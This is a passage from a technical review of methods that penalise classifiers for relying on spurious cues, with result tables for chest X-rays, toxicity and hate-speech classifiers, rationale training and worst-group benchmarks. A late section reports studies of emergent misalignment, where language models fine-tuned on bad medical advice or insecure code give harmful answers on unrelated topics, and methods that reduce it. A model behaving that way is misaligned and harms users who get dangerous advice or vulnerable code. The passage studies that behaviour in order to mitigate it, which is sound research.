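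Viviano and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in a specific part of the image, and they doubt that attribution maps can reveal whether a network has learned a shortcut. They note that their samples were small, the shifts between training and test data were large, they studied only medical images, and their methods can't act on cues inside the mask. A convolutional network can also learn a filter from the relevant region that responds to something outside it, which would distort the map without necessarily harming the prediction.

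I think the results of Viviano and colleagues support the slightly narrower conclusion that the overlap between an attribution map and a region that experts consider relevant is a poor guide to generalization. That overlap doesn't measure how much a model relies on the hospital or the view. They couldn't measure this reliance by switching the cue, since nobody can take the same X-ray in a different hospital with everything else unchanged.

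### Stopping on reversed validation data

ActDiff's large gain in the view experiment may not come from its penalty. Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for settings with a much wider range of λ. The new search selected a λ of about $10^{-12}$, so small that the penalty can hardly have influenced training, yet the AUC was 0.71, a little higher than before. They suspect that even tiny values of λ have a strong effect in this experiment because the boxes are small. I think the much lower learning rate or the choice of when to stop training is a more likely explanation.

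Another of their experiments points to the stopping time. All the methods in the table used validation data with the reversed correlation, both to choose λ and to decide which stage of training to keep. When the validation data had the same correlation as the training data, λ was set to 1 and the other settings stayed the same, the results were quite different:

| Training method | Hospital: validation AUC | Hospital: test AUC | View: validation AUC | View: test AUC |
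|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| RRR | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

When the X-ray view was the spurious feature, ActDiff's test AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.33, below that of the unpenalized network. The change in λ, from 1.6 to 1, is probably too small to explain this. A network might depend less on the view early in training, and only validation data with a different correlation would show that training should stop then. The unpenalized network's AUC also changed, from 0.20 to 0.37, so part of the difference may be due to chance or to details of the set-up.

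When the hospital was the spurious cue, the gains from GradMask and from shuffled copies remained. However, the validation scores did not reveal the problem. GradMask had the highest validation AUC, 0.98, but its AUC was 0.24 lower on the test data. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

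### Chest drains and hospital marks

Recent medical studies measure reliance more often, though not always in networks trained with a penalty. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) added a hospital mark to chest X-rays that come with written reports, and estimated how much of each prediction depended on the image and how much on the text. The text accounted for 71.7% of the prediction before the mark was added, and the image accounted for 77.7% afterward. The method detects this shift in a trained model but doesn't correct it.

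*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) estimates reliance on shortcuts from the order in which attribution maps rank image regions. It studied networks that can use a patient's sex as a shortcut when they diagnose fluid around the lungs or Alzheimer's disease. Weakening the identified regions in the input images improved worst-group accuracy, which is useful evidence, beyond the maps themselves, that those regions mattered.

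In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalized a network for relying on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a network can detect the treatment instead of the disease. The drain is medically meaningful but appears too late to help with the diagnosis. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

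Their penalty doesn't require a mask on the image. They took 600 X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs were uncorrelated, ran them through a pre-trained network, and calculated the average difference in hidden-layer activations between images with and without a drain. They then penalized the classifier for responding to changes in that direction. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data, and the penalties closed most of that gap.

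The classifier on top of the frozen network was linear, so its slope is the same for every image. If the slope is zero along the penalized direction, moving any distance in that direction doesn't change the classifier's output, and the staircase problem can't arise. But the drain may also be represented in other directions. Penalizing up to eight directions together worked better than penalizing one, and Fel and colleagues suggest this is because drains appear on different sides and in different positions, or because several cues accompany the disease.

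Fel and colleagues also tried to find the cues without labels for drains. A language model rated 120 features of the pre-trained network by how likely each was to be a spurious cue. Besides drains, it picked out heart-monitor leads, text markers and image borders, though it hadn't been asked to look for these by name. Penalizing the directions found in this way did as well as or better than training on balanced data in several cases. However, with only 25 test patients in each group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points. They also report no test that adds or removes a drain while keeping the rest of the X-ray the same.

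## Identity words and human rationales in language models

The words "text" and "video" predicted the label in film reviews only because experimenters had inserted them. In collections of online comments, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" correlate with the label without anyone planning it, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as abuse. These words also contribute to a comment's meaning, so deleting them could remove information the classifier needs.

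### Integrated gradients of identity words

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. Without a penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 8.5%. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

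where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $a_i$ is the integrated-gradients score of word $i$ for the toxic class, and $t_i$ is the target. The target is zero for words on a list of identity terms. For every other word it equals the current score, so those words add nothing to the penalty.

With the penalty, the two sentences got probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. Switching one word changed the output by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 83 without the penalty. This directly measures the model's reliance on that word, although for only one pair of sentences.

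A larger test used templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" (not toxic) and "You are a moronic ___" (toxic), with different identity terms in the gap:

| Training method | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gaps | False-negative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
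| Identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The false-positive gaps are the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, summed over all terms. Because the sentences differ only in the term, this sum is close to a measure of how often the prediction changes when one group's name is swapped for another's.

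However, a network could treat all the terms equally without ignoring them. If it added the same amount to the toxicity score for every identity term, its gaps would be zero, and its AUC wouldn't suffer because every template sentence contains a term. The low probability for "I am gay" is some evidence that this did not happen.

Replacing the terms with a single token automatically makes the gaps zero, since sentences that differ only in the term become identical. It also lowered F1 a lot, which Liu and Avci attribute to lost information. I doubt that fully explains the drop. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points over all comments and by 2.1 points on comments with identity terms. If a tenth of the comments contain such terms, they account for only about 0.2 of the 1.6 points, and the rest must come from comments that the replacement left unchanged. So something else probably went wrong in training,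 and the comparison exaggerates how much replacing the terms hurts performance.

Liu and Avci chose λ by F1 on held-out comments with the same bias as the training data, and still arrived at a large value, $10^6$. On Decoy MNIST, the same procedure would have favoured no penalty. The results probably differ because identity terms predict toxicity poorly even in the biased data, so the network loses little by ignoring them.

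The penalty lengthened training from one minute to 30, or to 6 with a coarser approximation of the integral. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the penalty also makes the network ignore an identity term even when someone uses the term itself as an insult.

### Penalizing the effect of masking a word

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, wanted a classifier to use group names in combination with their context. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of which annotators had labelled as hate speech, and took 25 group names from the most heavily weighted words of a simpler classifier. Their loss adds the squared importance of each group name:

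$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x\setminus w)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the list of names, $s$ is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", and $x\setminus w$ is the post with the word $w$ replaced by padding. In the simpler version, occlusion, $\phi$ is the change in score when padding replaces the word. In sampling and occlusion (SOC), a language model also replaces the neighbouring words $x_\delta$ many times, and $\phi$ is the average change in score.

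Both versions compare actual outputs with and without the word, so a network can't satisfy them just by being flat at the training points, as it can with input gradients. They differ in how they treat combinations of words. Suppose a classifier adds 4 to the hate score only when a group's name appears next to "vermin". In a post with both words, the name has an occlusion score of 4, so the penalty discourages the combination. Few of the contexts sampled for SOC will contain "vermin", so the SOC score is near zero and the penalty does little to discourage a rule that the classifier should have.

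Kennedy and colleagues tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups, assuming that none of them is hate speech. They repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using 10 of the names and 5,000 articles. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Training method | F1, Gab | News accuracy | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy |
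|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 67.9% | 77.8% | 55.4% | 92.3% |
| Group names removed | 63.4% | 89.8% | 54.6% | 92.5% |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1% | 89.4% | 53.8% | 95.4% |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 55.6% | 93.9% |
| SOC, α = 1 | 66.7% | 90.1% | 55.0% | 95.4% |

A classifier that never flags anything would get 100% accuracy on the news articles, so that accuracy means little without F1. With α = 1, SOC raised about as few false alarms as removing the names, and its F1 on Gab was 3.2 points higher. That difference is about two and a half standard errors, given the reported spread between runs, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty kept useful information that was lost by removing the names. On Stormfront the F1 scores hardly differ, but the penalty reduced false alarms and removing the names did not.

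Every news article contains a group name, so this test is more informative about reliance than a test on film reviews without the planted words. But it doesn't compare the same article with and without the name, so other words could be the reason the classifier stops flagging an article.

### What remains when the word is gone

After Kennedy and colleagues removed the names from both the training and test text, BERT still flagged about 10% of the news articles, so other features of the text caused these false alarms. Some of them may be proxies, which are features correlated with the one the user wants to suppress.

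The SOC scores offer weak evidence of this. In the ranking of words by average importance on Gab, the penalty moved "muslim" from 20th to 1,875th, but "mosques" only from 4th to 264th. The penalty uses the same scores, and "mosques" may be useful for detecting some kinds of hate speech. But a classifier that has stopped reacting to "Muslim" can still react to a related word.

A linear model makes the mechanism easy to see. Let $z$ mark membership of a group and $x$ be a proxy, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Suppose the biased labels depend only on $z$, with weight $b$, apart from noise unrelated to $x$. A model that can use only $x$ will learn the weight

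$$\frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)} = \rho b$$

and the gap between the groups' average scores shrinks by a factor of only $\rho^2$. With ρ = 0.8, 64% of the gap remains. The attribution to $z$ is exactly zero, and so is the flip rate for $z$, because the model doesn't use $z$ at all. Indeed, the penalty creates part of the problem, since training gives $x$ more weight once $z$ is unavailable.

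Proxies such as age also explain why hiding race did little in the experiment by Rieger and colleagues on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The wrongful-conviction rate is the share of defendants who did *not* reoffend but whom the network would have recommended for incarceration:

| Training method | Accuracy | Rate, Black defendants | Rate, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
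| Unpenalized | 67.8% | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| CDEP | 68.8% | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |

Hiding race guarantees a flip rate of zero for race, but the gap between the two rates fell only from 25 points to 21.

Rieger and colleagues used CDEP here to *raise* the importance of race. Both rates fell, and the gap shrank to 19 points. The gap was only 2 points smaller than with race hidden, and that difference is within the variation between the five runs, so the lower rates are better supported than the smaller gap.

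The lower rates may also have come with more missed reoffenders. If half of the defendants did not reoffend, and half of those were Black, the rates in the table mean that CDEP reduced wrongful recommendations by about 2.5% of all defendants. Accuracy rose by only 1 point, so the network must also have missed more defendants who did reoffend, about 1.5% of all defendants. A network that simply recommended incarceration less often would show a similar pattern.

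If the method worked as intended, changing a defendant's recorded race would alter the prediction more often than before, even though the error rates are closer together. Reducing reliance on a cue is therefore not always the right goal when the cue is correlated with everything else. The right goal depends on which notion of fairness is used, which Rieger and colleagues explicitly leave open.

### Matching the words that people highlight

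No list of forbidden words can include every proxy. One alternative is to ask people which words justify the label, and to discourage the model from using any others. The words people choose are called rationales. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of training a transformer called BigBird on rationales.

Each method adds a term that measures the mismatch between the model's attribution $\hat r_t$ for word $t$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the human mark $r_t$, which is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. The comparison covers six such terms. Squared error and absolute error are

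$$\frac1n\sum_t(\hat r_t - r_t)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_t|\hat r_t - r_t|$$

Huber loss is a mixture of the two, and cross-entropy and KL divergence treat the marks as probabilities. The sixth, order loss, is less strict:

$$\sum_{t:\,r_t=1}\left(\min\left(\frac{\hat r_t}{\max_{j:\,r_j=0}\hat r_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right)^2$$

It is zero as soon as every highlighted word has a higher attribution than every other word, however small the difference.

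The attributions came from the gradient multiplied by the input, the attention weights in the last layer, and a separately trained extractor. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each word when it combines information, which isn't the same as the word's effect on the output.

Joshi and colleagues trained on SST film reviews and tested on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and a set of longer film reviews. They also trained on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on MNLI, another data set for the same task. Here are five of the 19 models, with accuracies for reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs, averaged over three runs:

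| Training method | SST (seen) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (seen) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.2% | 46.2% |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 78.8% | 52.4% |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 55.3% |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 76.9% | 50.3% |
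| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 40.9% |

The five models are within half a point of each other on SST, but they differ by more than 21 points on the long film reviews. No model did significantly better than the baseline on the data it was trained for, so ordinary test accuracy can't be used to tell the good models from the bad ones. Order loss was the best of the five on MNLI but nearly the worst on reviews, so the right loss depends on the task.

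A second test used contrast sets, in which people edit test examples so that the correct label changes, for instance by turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews from IMDb, this score rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with input × gradient and absolute error. On a contrast set for sentence pairs, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

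A contrast set changes the core features and checks that the answer changes too, whereas a flip test changes the cue and checks that the answer stays the same. The gain on IMDb is therefore good evidence that the model responds more to sentiment. It is weaker evidence about any particular cue, and nobody had identified one here.

The third test used artificial sentences to check specific abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors. Five of the six losses significantly lowered the failure rate when the attributions came from input × gradient. The results were mixed with attention and worse than the baseline with the learned extractor.

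### Word lists, and sixteen highlighted reviews

Highlighting words in every review is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues also tried two ready-made lists of sentiment words, AFINN and SenticNet, and marked every listed word as important. With input × gradient and absolute error, the lists did about as well as individual rationales: 94.1% against 94.6% on Yelp, and 95.8% against 95.5% on the long film reviews. On the IMDb contrast set they did slightly better, with 83.5% against 81.5%. (The table gives exactly the same 83.5%, with the same standard deviation, for attention, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

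The lists did worse on the artificial sentences, where only one of the models trained with them beat the baseline. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the lists contain general knowledge that carries over to new kinds of reviews, but that relying on them may hurt performance on harder examples, which require knowledge specific to a data set.

Some other results make it less clear that the gains come from the content of the rationales. Accuracy on the long film reviews was 96.5% with rationales for a well-chosen 5% of the reviews, 93.5% with rationales for 50%, and 95.5% with rationales for all of them. In another experiment, the researchers started with 1,000 labelled reviews and compared ways of using extra annotation time. They report that 30 minutes of highlighting, which is enough for only 16 reviews, helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling new reviews.

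The 16 highlighted reviews probably didn't teach the model much about sentiment. The extra loss term may act partly as a general regularizer, as it seems to have done in visual question answering. Training with randomly highlighted words would test this. The result may also be partly due to chance, since the baseline's accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of nearly 7 points over three runs.

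Later results are also mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four transformers of 110 to 160 million parameters to match their attention weights to human rationales on six data sets. This training sometimes helped on new topics, particularly with BERT, but the gains were inconsistent across tasks and models. A rationale usually counts as highly informative if the model is about as confident when it sees only the highlighted words, but they found that such rationales weren't especially likely to improve classification. Like the attention models in *ER-TEST*, theirs constrain attention instead of attributions in the strict sense. The study also measured performance on unmodified text, not the effect of changing a cue.

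### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Attribution penalties seem to have been used mostly on models of about BERT's size. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, a recent example, penalizes gradients at known cue words and reports average and worst-group accuracy on film reviews. For larger language models, researchers have mostly used attributions to select what to remove, or have constrained something other than attributions.

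Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, train models without specifying the spurious cue. They first train a transformer with a loss that discourages overconfident predictions, then train a second one with randomly masked attention positions and align its remaining attention weights with those of the first. They measure success by accuracy on shifted test data. In their preliminary experiments on photographs, the network relied much more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They warn that removing a weak cue could leave a model relying more heavily on a strong one, a concern relevant to any penalty on a known cue.

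Another approach edits the internal features of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which profession is correlated with gender. It then ranks the autoencoder's features by their attribution in a probe for gender, sets the highest-ranked ones to zero, and measures accuracy for profession on unbiased data. *Aligned Training* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

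This test does not penalize attributions during training. The accuracy shows whether removing the features helps the classifier, but gender could remain in features that the probe ranked lower. Changing only the gendered words in each text and comparing the two predictions would measure that directly.

*TAME* (2026) uses attributions to edit the training data and so reduce emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. The method scores how much each training token contributes to this effect and masks the highest-scoring ones during fine-tuning. Masking the top 40% reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model. Masking the same number of random tokens did not reduce them, so the method passes the kind of check that CDEP failed on grey squares.

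The high-scoring tokens were mostly words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "just", which overstate the certainty of the advice, rather than medical terms. A person writing a mask in advance might well have marked the medical terms. The outcome measure is the rate of misaligned answers, which is the behaviour of interest, but it doesn't measure reliance on a cue in the input.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, also treat emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation, in this case between the task and a malicious persona that runs through all the training examples. They fine-tune the model once in the usual way and find the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix, given by two vectors $u$ and $v$. They then discard that model and start again, removing this direction from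 every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

This limits what the weights can learn, without using explanations in the loss or labels for the cue. The gradient here is of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas RRR penalizes the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code made 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions misaligned. The new method reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method, which removes labelled directions from the hidden-layer activations during fine-tuning, left 0.5% of answers misaligned and produced vulnerable code in 84.8% of test cases.

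The method worked less well on political slant. Fine-tuning a smaller model on financial advice from Reddit, most of it from right-leaning posts, raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With the projection, it rose only to 0.397, so nearly half of the shift remained. As with *TAME*, these results measure the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, not how its output changes when someone alters a cue.

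One comparison suggests that proxies can also arise inside a network. The researchers tried the same projection with a direction found from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. After one pass through the training data, 0.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but after a second pass 3.3% were. The researchers attribute the rise to the model encoding the persona in new directions.

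## Penalties without hand-drawn masks: comparing two classifiers' maps

Labeling a photograph as showing a bird in front of water is much quicker than tracing the water. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use only labels of this kind. They train one network to predict the class and another to predict the cue, and penalize overlap between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The cue network's map replaces a hand-drawn mask.

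### One training step

Both networks are ResNet-50s that start from weights trained on ordinary photographs. For each batch, the method:

1. runs every image through both networks;
2. takes the label network's score for the correct class and the cue network's score for the correct cue;
3. computes a Grad-CAM map for each score from the last convolutional layers and rescales it to between 0 and 1;
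4. updates both networks to reduce

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{cue}} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(G_{\text{label}}, G_{\text{cue}})$$

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses, and $S$ measures how similar the two maps $G$ are.

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by an average gradient, and differentiating those weights would normally require second derivatives, as in RRR. Medina and colleagues avoid this by "detaching" the gradients, treating the weights as constants during the update. At the end of a ResNet-50, a feature map's Grad-CAM weight is its final-layer weight divided by the number of cells. Because this weight is treated as constant, the penalty can change where a background pattern shows up, but it can't directly reduce the final-layer weight on that pattern. Training still takes about twice as long as usual, probably mostly because there are two networks.

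The penalty also updates the cue network, so the two maps could avoid overlapping even though both networks use the background. For example, the cue network could recognize water from the left half of the picture while the label network uses the water in the right half.

Medina and colleagues screened eleven versions of $S$ and tested five fully. The negative mean absolute difference between the maps gave the best worst-group accuracy on four of their five benchmarks. This version doesn't quite measure overlap, because it rewards maps that divide the whole image between them. For example, the three-cell maps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) don't overlap, but $S$ is −2/3, and either network can lower it to −1 by also highlighting the third cell.

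### Worst-group accuracy

The main alternative is GroupDRO, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It also needs a cue label for every training image. It sorts the images into groups by class and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. A large network can fit every training image, which brings all the groups' losses close to zero and leaves little for GroupDRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to add strong weight decay or stop training early.

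These are worst-group accuracies from Medina and colleagues, averaged over three runs. The eX2L column uses the mean absolute difference throughout:

| Data | Standard training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 25.1 ± 2.5% | 63.8 ± 3.5% | 67.6 ± 1.4% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 ± 21.1% | 86.0 ± 1.2% | 87.5 ± 0.6% |
| Blond hair, with gender as the cue | 39.6 ± 2.6% | 84.1 ± 0.6% | 82.6 ± 2.0% |
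| Dog breeds, easy | 84.1 ± 2.0% | 90.3 ± 1.0% | 88.1 ± 1.1% |
| Dog breeds, hard | 54.9 ± 2.5% | 54.4 ± 1.4% | 66.3 ± 8.7% |

The digits have only two classes (0–4 and 5–9) and two colours, so this task is easier than the ten-colour one on which CDEP reached 31.0%. The experimenters also flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that classified the digits perfectly by shape would score about 75%, only about 7 points above eX2L's 67.6%.

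Medina and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-group validation accuracy. This selection method requires cue labels for the validation images too.

eX2L's lead over GroupDRO is 3.8 points on the digits and 1.5 on Waterbirds, less than two standard errors in both cases, and GroupDRO is ahead on two of the other three tasks. Mixed results like these are common. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark.

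The lead over standard training is much larger, but that baseline varies widely with training settings. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from standard training with the usual settings and 6.7% when they stopped early. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.5% for standard training after careful tuning.

Medina and colleagues also changed the mix of training images. In both parts of their Waterbirds data, landbirds outnumber waterbirds even on water (18.4% of the images against 11.6% in one part, 30.2% against 19.1% in the other). A network that used only the background would be most accurate if it always predicted "landbird". The 23.7% may therefore be due as much to the shortage of waterbirds as to the background.

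### The penalty or the sampling?

eX2L and GroupDRO draw equally from all groups during training, and the standard baseline doesn't. With four equal groups, the background carries no information about the bird, so a network has little reason to use it, with or without a penalty.

An ablation in the appendix of Medina and colleagues compares eX2L with random and with balanced sampling. These are worst-group accuracies on validation data:

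| Similarity measure | Digits, random | Digits, balanced | Waterbirds, random | Waterbirds, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 5.4% | 66.4% | 53.4% | 85.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 64.1% | 18.1% | 85.7% |
| Range over all eleven | 0–22.4% | 55.2–67.8% | 15.8–53.4% | 79.7–85.7% |

With random sampling, the penalty doesn't solve the problem on the digits under any of the eleven measures. On Waterbirds it may help somewhat, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Balanced sampling accounts for most of the difference.

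The comparison lacks a network trained with balanced sampling and no penalty. Idrissi and colleagues trained such networks on the usual version of Waterbirds and got 87.6 ± 1.6%, compared with 87.1 ± 3.4% for GroupDRO. The training mix was different, so this isn't a direct comparison with eX2L's 87.5%, but it gives no reason to think the penalty helps on this task.

Balanced sampling also has risks. The usual Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. If that group makes up a quarter of every batch, each of its images appears about 21 times as often as it would under random sampling, and the network may memorize them. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes instead of groups and saw worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on two data sets. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent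 this.

### The hard dog-breed task

The best evidence for the penalty itself comes from Spawrious, because balancing changes little there. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to make pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In the hard task, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap the settings between the two pairs, so a network that used only the background would always choose a breed from the wrong pair and score 0%.

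Each breed appears equally often in its two training settings, so the groups are already balanced. The groups that matter at test time, such as bulldogs in deserts, have no training images, and resampling can't supply them. This fits with GroupDRO doing no better than standard training.

eX2L scored 11.9 points more than GroupDRO, but with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few runs. Of the five versions of $S$, only two beat GroupDRO. One of the others averaged 38.0% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, and the mean of all five is 53.8%, slightly below GroupDRO. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, eX2L's lead shrank to 2.8 points (50.4% against 47.7%).

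I suspect the penalty helps on this task, but unreliably. A useful control would be to train the cue network on shuffled cue labels. If the gain remained, it would come from some general effect of the extra loss. CDEP's gain on grey squares with the wrong mask seems to have come from such an effect.

### Colour and shape in the same place

It's hard to see how separate maps could stop a network from using a digit's colour. The label network could use the colour in the top half of the digit while the cue network uses the colour in the bottom half. Medina and colleagues report that eX2L's maps concentrate on the digits' edges, but the edges are coloured too. The ablation suggests that the network learned to use shape because of the balanced batches, in which colour no longer predicts the class.

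Medina and colleagues discuss hair colour and gender, where the same hair pixels are useful to both networks. They suggest the mean absolute difference is too strict in this case. Cosine similarity did better and matched GroupDRO at 84.1%.

A map of where the cue is visible may also miss what a network infers from the cue's absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) added coloured patches to images of benign skin lesions. Penalizing attribution to the patches gave good accuracy on images without the bias, and accuracy rose further when the penalty also covered the evidence that the network drew from a missing patch.

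Besides accuracy and heat maps, Medina and colleagues measured the distance between each network's average internal representations of birds on land and birds on water. It was 20 for eX2L, 128 for GroupDRO and 144 for standard training. So eX2L's representation probably contains less information about the background, although these distances also depend on the scale of the representation. But a network can represent the background without using it, and GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was almost as high as eX2L's. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so one could test whether a network uses the background by pasting each bird onto both kinds and counting how often the network's answer changes. Medina and colleagues don't report such a test.

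### Masks from a sentence

An earlier method, from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), needs no labels for the cue. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to compute Grad-CAM maps for the captions "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird", then averages them into a map $A$ with values from 0 to 1. The loss penalizes the absolute input gradient at each pixel, weighted by $1-A$. This is close to RRR with a soft mask over everything CLIP doesn't identify as part of the bird.

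This method raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points over the next-best method when 5% of the training images went against the usual link between bird and background, and by 15.2 points when none did. On its own, CLIP often classified the birds less accurately than an ordinary network, so it can apparently help locate a bird without being able to tell landbirds from waterbirds.

Petryk and colleagues also ran an experiment much like a wrong-mask control. In the training set with no exceptions, the labels fit bird type and background equally well. They kept the images and labels but changed the captions to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", then tested the network on classifying backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. The same penalty could thus push the network towards either task, so the content of the captions matters.

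The method fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region. Petryk and colleagues say it works only for cues that occupy different pixels from the core features, so it wouldn't help with coloured digits.

De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, locate the cue by training a network to predict it from small patches of the image. They then grey out or add noise to the patches where the network is most confident. In one test, a classifier predicted gender from photographs in which some women but no men had blond hair. Greying out those patches raised accuracy for men from 60% to 69% but lowered it for women from 88% to 80%, so it mostly evened out the errors between the groups and hardly reduced them overall. Training on balanced data gave 80% for men and 85% for women.

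### SITAR: noise on suspicious directions

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a method called SITAR that uses neither masks nor cue labels. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$, its latent dimensions, from which a second network can reconstruct the image. A term in the loss encourages these dimensions to capture separate factors, such as colour in one and slant in another. SITAR then computes how strongly each dimension $j$ correlates with the label, $v_j = |\text{corr}(\mu_j, y)|$, where $\mu_j$ is the dimension's value before sampling noise. It adds noise in proportion:

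$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\, v_j\, e_j, \qquad e_j \sim N(0,1)$$

The classifier has to give the right answer from the noisy $\bar z$ and also give nearly the same output for $z$ and $\bar z$. For a linear classifier with weights $w_j$, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is

$$\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\, w_j^2$$

so training penalizes each weight by the squared correlation of its dimension. For other classifiers and small noise, Pal and colleagues derive a similar penalty on the slopes, plus a term for curvature. It resembles an input-gradient penalty whose mask comes from correlations.

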